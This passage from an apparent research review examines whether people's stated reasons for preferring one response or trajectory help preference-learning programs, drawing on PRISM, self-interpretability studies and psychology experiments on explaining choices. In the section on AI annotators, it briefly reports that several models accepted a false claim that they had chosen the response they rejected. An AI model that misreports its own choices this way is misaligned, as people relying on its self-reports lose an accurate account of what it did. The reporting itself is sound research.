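But general liking probably isn't the whole explanation. When Chen and colleagues considered all seven quality ratings together, each reason was linked mainly with the rating for the same attribute. Those links ranged from 0.20 to 0.58, while the average links with other attributes were between 0.00 and 0.07.

### How "it was more factual" can hide length

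Participants tended to see longer responses as more factual and as covering more viewpoints, so length can influence a choice through the impression it creates. Someone might prefer the longer of two responses because it seems more factual, and give that as their reason. They have reported their impression accurately, but they may not know that length produced it.

A program that measures factuality differently could draw the wrong conclusion. Suppose two responses contain the same facts, but one is longer by 1 on a common scale. The program records a tie on factuality. It starts with equal probabilities for two sets of weights on factuality and length, (0.8, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.8), and uses a coefficient of 2.5 for both kinds of answer.

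| What the person does | Belief (wants factuality / wants length) |
|---|---|
| Has not yet answered | 50/50 |
| Chooses the longer response | 41/59 |
| Also says "it was more factual" | 69/31 |

If length drives this person's choices, the choice moved the program's estimate in the right direction, and the person's sincere reason then reversed it. The program would now overestimate how often the person prefers a short, accurate response.

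The reason a person gives may still be a better guide to what they want from an assistant. If someone who values factuality learned that the longer response contained no more facts, they might prefer the shorter one. A designer trying to predict the next choice should give more weight to length, but one who wants responses that people would approve of after checking them has more reason to trust the answer "factual". PRISM doesn't show which responses those would be, because nobody asked participants to check.

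The weak links between participants' reasons and text features also depend on how the researchers measured those features. They measured factuality by counting numbers and capitalised words, which is a poor guide to whether a response is correct. This count was almost unrelated to how factual participants thought the response was, and most of the other measures also matched participants' impressions poorly. A better measure of factuality might be more strongly linked to the reasons.

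This objection doesn't apply to length, which a program can count exactly. But participants weren't given length as a reason to rate, so the result doesn't show that they would have denied its influence.

People's general priorities followed the same pattern. Participants who ranked an attribute highly in the initial survey didn't rate responses with more of the matching text feature noticeably higher, but they gave higher ratings to models that *other* participants considered strong on that attribute. So people's stated priorities can be informative even when a program's measure of the attribute makes their answers look inconsistent.

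### Predicting choices from reasons and requests

A stricter test is whether reasons help predict new choices. Chen and colleagues started with a model trained on other people's ratings. It put 65.8% of response pairs in the right order. They then added different kinds of information from other conversations with the person whose choices they were predicting.

| Information added | Change in accuracy (percentage points) |
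|---|---|
| Reasons given in other conversations | −0.17 |
| Weights estimated from the person's other ratings | −0.02 |
| Concrete requests and comments about responses | +0.13 |
| No personal information, but a better general model | +1.11 |

The reasons brought no detectable improvement, though concrete comments, such as requests for shorter answers, helped slightly (95% interval: 0.02 to 0.24 points). Chen and colleagues did not correct for making 12 such comparisons, so this small gain could be due to chance.

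The evidence is stronger that people's requests about length are related to the weight they give it. Participants who had asked for shorter answers in other conversations gave less credit for length, and those who had asked for longer ones gave more. This held even when the analysis used only requests from earlier conversations. The seven relative priorities from the survey added no detectable information about how much length mattered to each participant.

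A request such as "make it shorter" has two advantages over "it was more factual". It names a property the program can measure, and it shows whether the person wants more or less of it. The feature question for cars has the first advantage when it lists speed or distance, as long as people take these terms to mean what the program measures.

Reasons may still be useful even though they failed to predict new choices. Participants had a median of only six conversations, and even weights estimated directly from their ratings didn't help. The reasons were also ratings of broad attributes, which the test applied to different conversations. Basu and colleagues instead use a reason to interpret the choice it explains, and their program measures the features directly. The PRISM results are therefore a warning mainly about lists of broad qualities such as "factual" or "helpful".

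The concrete comments also had weaknesses. The researchers identified them with fixed rules that caught only about a fifth of the requests for shorter or longer answers. They found requests for a shorter answer from 7% of participants and for a longer one from 24%, so most people gave no usable comment about length. Asking everyone directly might work better, but the study didn't test this.

### Reasons from AI annotators

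Researchers can check a language model's reasons in a similar way when it does the comparing. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on the choices of 100 imaginary people, each with random weights on five attributes. The training examples never stated the weights, but the models could report them moderately well. Their reports had correlations of 0.54 and 0.50 with the weights they used, compared with 0.10 and −0.01 for models without this training. Practice at reporting other weights raised the correlations to 0.74 and 0.75, and also improved reports about preferences the researchers hadn't trained into the models. Plunkett and colleagues don't claim that the models introspect, since training a model to choose in a certain way may also teach it to describe itself that way. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*,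 criticise other studies that do claim something like introspection. For one kind of study, they showed that a simple classifier could match the models' reports about their internal states by looking only at the input. They consider Plunkett and colleagues' controls strong, but agree that the models may be recalling stored knowledge about themselves rather than observing a decision as they make it. Stored knowledge could be enough for reporting general weights, but it is less useful for the feature question, which is about what decided a particular case. Wu's experiments give another reason for caution. When Wu told 15 models that they had preferred the response they had rejected, nine almost always objected, but the other six accepted the mistake in 4% to 33% of cases. For one model, DeepSeek-R1, the rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7% when its first answer contained only the choice and no reasons.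 Even an accurate report from an AI annotator describes the model's own weights, so it helps a program learn what a person wants only if the model's preferences match that person's.

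## What the extra question costs, and how it affects the choice

Even an accurate reason takes time to give, so comparing methods after the same number of pairs favours the follow-ups. Basu and colleagues compared methods this way and didn't report times. Peng and colleagues recorded how long people took but didn't give their three groups equal time. Neither study shows whether people could have taught the program as much by using the extra time to compare more pairs.

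### Information per second

We can compare the methods fairly by dividing the information in each answer by the time it takes. As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose a passenger takes 23 seconds to watch two clips and choose one, which gives the program 0.4 bits. The feature question takes 7 more seconds and gives another 0.3 bits. The comparison yields about 0.017 bits per second and the follow-up about 0.043. The follow-up answer contains less information, but it has the higher rate because the passenger doesn't have to watch two more clips.

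The result reverses when the options are quick to judge. If a choice takes 5 seconds in total and still gives 0.4 bits, or 0.08 bits per second, a new comparison is a better use of time than a follow-up question.

| Time to watch and choose | Ten minutes of comparisons only | Ten minutes of comparisons with follow-ups |
|---|---|---|
| 23 seconds | 26 pairs, 10.4 bits | 20 pairs, 14 bits |
| 5 seconds | 120 pairs, 48 bits | 50 pairs, 35 bits |

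With these amounts of information, the two uses of time are equally good when a comparison takes about 9 seconds. When a comparison takes 23 seconds, a follow-up worth 0.3 bits is worthwhile only if it takes less than about 17 seconds. Most people can pick an item from a short list in that time, but typing a sentence may take longer.

The totals in the table are too high for a real session, because later answers partly repeat earlier ones. The information also varies from pair to pair, and a reason that only repeats the choice, as it might for cars C and D, would waste all 7 seconds. A program could estimate the information and time for each possible question and ask the one that gives the most information per second, much as QUIVER does when choosing between a comparison and an adjustment.

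### How people rated the work

Peng and colleagues asked the 12 people in each group to rate four statements about the task from 1 to 7, including "I was frustrated with providing labels". Compared with the group that answered plain comparisons, the group that also judged every feature took longer (p = 0.03), found the task harder (p = 0.02) and was more frustrated (p = 0.01). The group that judged every feature and also described which ones mattered showed no significant increase in time (p = 0.41), difficulty (p = 0.43) or frustration (p = 0.19).

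This pattern is strange because the people who wrote descriptions had the most to do. Peng and colleagues suggest that describing what matters feels more natural than giving feedback on every feature, but this group did both. Chance differences between small groups could easily produce the same result. Even the increase in time for the other group is uncertain, because the researchers used one-sided tests and the increase would not have been significant at the usual 5% level in a two-sided test.

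The descriptions may have taken extra time even though the difference wasn't statistically significant. Suppose plain comparisons took an average of 10 minutes, with a standard deviation of 3 minutes in every group. The paper's test statistic for time would then correspond to an average increase of about 0.3 minutes, with a 95% interval from 2.2 minutes less to 2.8 minutes (28%) more. If the true increase were 1.5 minutes, a study of this size would fail to detect it about two times in three.

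Two other details may have made the work seem easier than it would be in practice. Participants applied reward functions the researchers had given them, so they could look up whether a feature mattered instead of working out their own reasons. The researchers also rejected low-effort responses, such as blank answers or the same answer to every question. This is sensible for data quality, but it could remove some of the people who found the questions most tiresome.

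Basu and colleagues' ten students rated the feature question positively, averaging 5.8 for usefulness and 5.9 for making the car's workings more transparent on a 7-point scale. Their average across all the statements about the experience was 6.0. The paper also reports that all the students agreed they would answer feature questions to help the car learn, even if it was extra work. But the statement they rated, "I liked when I did not have to answer feature queries", isn't quite the same, and the paper gives no average for it.

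The students rated only the new method on these statements, so there are no ratings of plain comparisons to compare with theirs. They also knew the study was about the question, and each answered it at most 20 times. Someone teaching their own car over several weeks might lose patience with the question.

### Did the follow-up make choices more reliable?

The students gave their highest rating, 6.3, to the statement that feature questions helped them compare the two trajectories. People in the earlier pilot rated it 6.0, and their choices seemed consistent with that rating. Their average rationality coefficient was 5.65 with feature questions and 1.6 without.

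The pilot can't show that the question caused this difference, because the program chose simpler pairs when it could ask about features. People may also have looked more carefully because they expected to explain themselves.

A less welcome explanation is that people started choosing whichever option they could justify with a feature on the list. If a passenger likes a car because the ride feels calm, but "calm" isn't on the list, the program will treat the choice as partly random. If the passenger expects a feature question and decides by speed and clearance instead, the coefficient will rise, even though the choices are now a worse guide to what the passenger enjoys.

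Researchers could separate these explanations by showing everyone the same pairs, adding the follow-up for a random half, and repeating the pairs later. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) gives a rough baseline for consistency when no explanation is required. Ten people compared the same AI responses again after three days, with their earlier choices hidden, and preferred the same response in 68% of 75 comparisons. We would expect this agreement if people picked the response they truly preferred 80% of the time and their errors on the two days were independent (0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68). If a follow-up raised that 80% to 90%, agreement should rise to 82%.

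Research on verbal reports gives some support to the idea that explaining makes people more careful. *Do procedures for verbal reporting of thinking have to be reactive* (2011) combined 94 studies with nearly 3,500 participants. People who simply said their thoughts aloud performed about as well as people who worked in silence, while people who had to describe or explain their thoughts and actions performed better. Both kinds of reporting tended to slow people down. However, the tasks in these studies had correct answers. So did the task in Peng and colleagues' study, where participants applied a known rule, but a passenger choosing between two cars has no rule to check against.

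### Reasons given before a choice

Some well-known experiments found that explaining preferences made them worse, as judged against expert opinion. In *Thinking too much*, Wilson and Schooler (1991) asked 49 students to taste and rate strawberry jams. Some of the students first analysed why they liked or disliked each jam. Their ratings correlated with experts' ratings at 0.11, compared with 0.55 for the other students. In another study, 243 students chose between college courses. Analysing reasons and evaluating every attribute of every course each moved their choices away from expert opinion.

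To explain the two effects, Wilson and Schooler propose that giving reasons can focus people on the wrong criteria, while evaluating many attributes shows them that every option has good and bad points, so they distinguish less between the options. According to Thorsteinson and Withrow (2009), in *Does unconscious thought outperform conscious thought on complex decisions*, evaluating every attribute did more harm than giving reasons. This would be a stronger argument against Peng and colleagues' questions about every feature than against a single feature question.

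A preference that differs from experts' isn't necessarily a mistake, so Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993), in *Introspecting About Reasons Can Reduce Post-Choice Satisfaction*, measured whether people were happy with their own choices. They showed 43 students five posters, two of famous paintings and three humorous ones. About half the students wrote down why they liked or disliked each poster, and the rest wrote about their studies and career plans. Each student then privately picked a poster to take home. Among students who had not given reasons, 95% took a painting, compared with 64% of those who had.

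About three and a half weeks later, the students who had given reasons were less satisfied with their posters, judging by questions such as whether they had hung them up and how much they would sell them for. Wilson and colleagues think people focus on reasons that are easy to put into words. Someone may enjoy a Monet but find it easier to say that a haystack is a boring subject, and then adopt the attitude those words imply until their original taste returns.

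The same thing could happen with a learned driving style. Basu and colleagues' students usually preferred the car that learned from feature questions, but they judged it as part of the same study. If explaining their choices temporarily changed what they valued, the car could have matched those values and disappointed them a few weeks later. The poster study is small, though, and its participants explained their views before choosing, whereas Basu and colleagues asked for a reason after each choice.

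### How well the effect has held up

The MIT Press Reader's *What the Science Actually Says About Unconscious Decision Making* criticises the usual reading of the jam study. The students' ratings closely matched the reasons they had written, so they either knew what their ratings were based on or felt they ought to be consistent. Most of them also tasted all five jams before explaining their reactions to any, so they may have mixed up or forgotten the tastes. In an early version, people who gave reasons right after tasting each jam agreed more with the experts, but only five people did this. A passenger who answers a feature question just after watching two clips has less to remember.

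Later experiments had mixed results. Tordesillas and Chaiken (1999), in *Thinking too much or too little*, repeated the course study with some changes. Students who reflected on their decisions processed the information less thoroughly and were generally worse at telling important details from unimportant ones. They also said they had not weighted the information as they should have. But when Thorsteinson and Withrow had 153 students rate four apartments, those who spent four minutes listing reasons gave ratings similar to everyone else's. The researchers had described the apartments in words, one attribute at a time, so the reasons were probably easier to state than reasons for liking a taste or a picture.

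*The Devil Is in the Deliberation* (Nordgren and Dijksterhuis, 2009) comes closest to testing the rationality coefficient. Participants rated the same items twice, less than an hour apart. Some had to think hard and come up with clear reasons before each rating, and others had to go with their first impression. The table shows the average change between the two ratings on a 50-point scale.

| Items | People | Change after generating reasons | Change after first impressions | Change with no instruction |
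|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese characters | 32 | 7.9 | 5.8 | Not tested |
| Paintings | 73 | 3.8 | 3.1 | Not tested |
| Jellybean flavours | 60 | 4.7 | 3.2 | 3.4 |

People who generated reasons were less consistent each time, although the first two results only just reached significance. Nordgren and Dijksterhuis also describe an earlier study in which people judged faces that varied on six dimensions. Those who thought about their reasons weighted the dimensions less consistently from one face to the next. In a reward learner, such shifting weights would lower the rationality coefficient, because no single set of weights would fit all the choices.

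Basu and colleagues' pilot suggests the opposite, but both results could be right. In two further experiments, Nordgren and Dijksterhuis found that the loss of consistency depended on how complex the information was. Two cars that differ only in speed and clearance are much simpler than a painting. If this explains the conflicting results, a designer should be more cautious about asking for reasons when the options differ in many ways.

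There is also reason for caution about this line of research. Dijksterhuis is best known for the related claim that people make better complex decisions when they are distracted from thinking about the options. The MIT Press Reader reports that many researchers could not replicate that effect, and that an experiment with almost 400 people did not find it. The original studies of both effects used small samples, though failing to find a benefit from distraction doesn't disprove a harm from giving reasons.

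### Reasons given after a choice

If the program records each choice before asking why, the question can't change that choice, but it can change later ones. After one or two follow-ups, a passenger will expect another, and may start looking for a reason while watching the clips, before making a choice.

Expecting the follow-up question may also slow the choice itself. In Nordgren and Dijksterhuis's first experiment, people took 4.6 seconds to rate each character when they had to generate reasons and 2.4 seconds when they didn't, although they never had to state the reasons. In the illustrative example, the follow-up took 7 seconds. If expecting it added 10 seconds to each choice, a pair would take 40 seconds and yield 0.7 bits, or 0.0175 bits per second. Plain comparisons yield almost the same rate, so the follow-up's advantage would disappear unless the extra thought also made the choices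 more informative. A study that times only the follow-up question would miss the extra time spent choosing.

Explaining an answer can also strengthen it. In *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes* (2018), Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues had 140 people rate political statements on a tablet, which then secretly moved two of their answers to the opposite side of the scale. Some participants only had to confirm their answers, and others also had to explain them. People corrected about half of the altered answers. When they rated the statements again, both groups had moved towards the altered positions, but the group that gave explanations had moved considerably more. The difference remained a week later, and the researchers found the same pattern with another 232 people.

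In a normal feature question, people explain a choice they actually made, so the effect should be less harmful. Still, a passenger who picks a car almost at random and then says "clearance" may pay more attention to clearance from then on. The program would then receive consistent answers and assign high confidence to a preference that its own question had helped create.

### Preparing people once

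A designer could instead ask people to reflect once, before a set of judgments. *Activating the Annotator* (2026) tested an extra step designed to draw on annotators' lived experience when they judged how harmful texts were. Sixty people took this step and 44 did not, and each person judged ten items. The median session lasted 51.4 minutes with the step and 43.8 minutes without it, but the time spent on the judgments did not differ significantly. The step therefore added about 46 seconds per item, which would fall below 5 seconds if the same preparation served for 100 items.

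The step also changed people's answers. The average harm rating rose from 2.78 to 3.12, and the share of judgments that a text targeted no one fell from 15.0% to 9.3%. People may have noticed harm they would otherwise have missed, or the preparation may have made them expect harm. Harm ratings aren't preferences, but the same problem would arise if a driving program began by asking passengers to think about safety. Merker and colleagues' instruction to focus on one feature also changes the choice, but that change is deliberate and the program accounts for it.

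### Asking about only some pairs

Asking for reasons on only a sample of pairs reduces both the work and the influence on other choices. ReCouPLe kept most of its accuracy with reasons for 25% of its pairs, though the reasons in that test repeated a single sentence. The table applies the earlier illustrative numbers to different schedules, assuming that people spend 20 of the 23 seconds watching the clips and that expecting a question doesn't slow them down.

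| When the program asks for a reason | Average time per pair | Average information per pair | Information per minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 23 seconds | 0.40 bits | 1.04 bits |
| After every choice | 30 seconds | 0.70 bits | 1.40 bits |
| After a quarter of the choices | 24.8 seconds | 0.48 bits | 1.15 bits |
| For a quarter of the pairs, once all the choices are over | 29.8 seconds | 0.48 bits | 0.96 bits |

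If the follow-up questions wait until all the comparisons are done, they can't influence any choice, but the passenger has to watch the clips again, so this does worse than never asking. Adding follow-ups to only the last quarter of the pairs avoids the repeat viewing and still leaves the earlier choices uninfluenced. However, the program then gets the reasons too late to use them in selecting the earlier pairs.

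If the program asks "why" after a random quarter of the pairs, researchers can measure the question's effect by checking whether people choose differently just after explaining a choice. This works less well if people prepare a reason for every pair in case they are asked.

The program could also ask when someone seems unsure, such as when they go back and forth between the options. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) recorded how annotators read pairs of AI responses. Those who switched between the two responses at least twice were more likely to disagree with other annotators, while those who reread a response were more likely to agree. Recording how people read takes no extra time from them. The annotators also picked a reason from a short list, such as "more accurate" or "more concise", but the link between sharing a reason and agreeing on the choice was not quite statistically significant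 (p = 0.055). Someone who is torn between two options may find it hardest to say why they chose one, so the program should let them skip the question.
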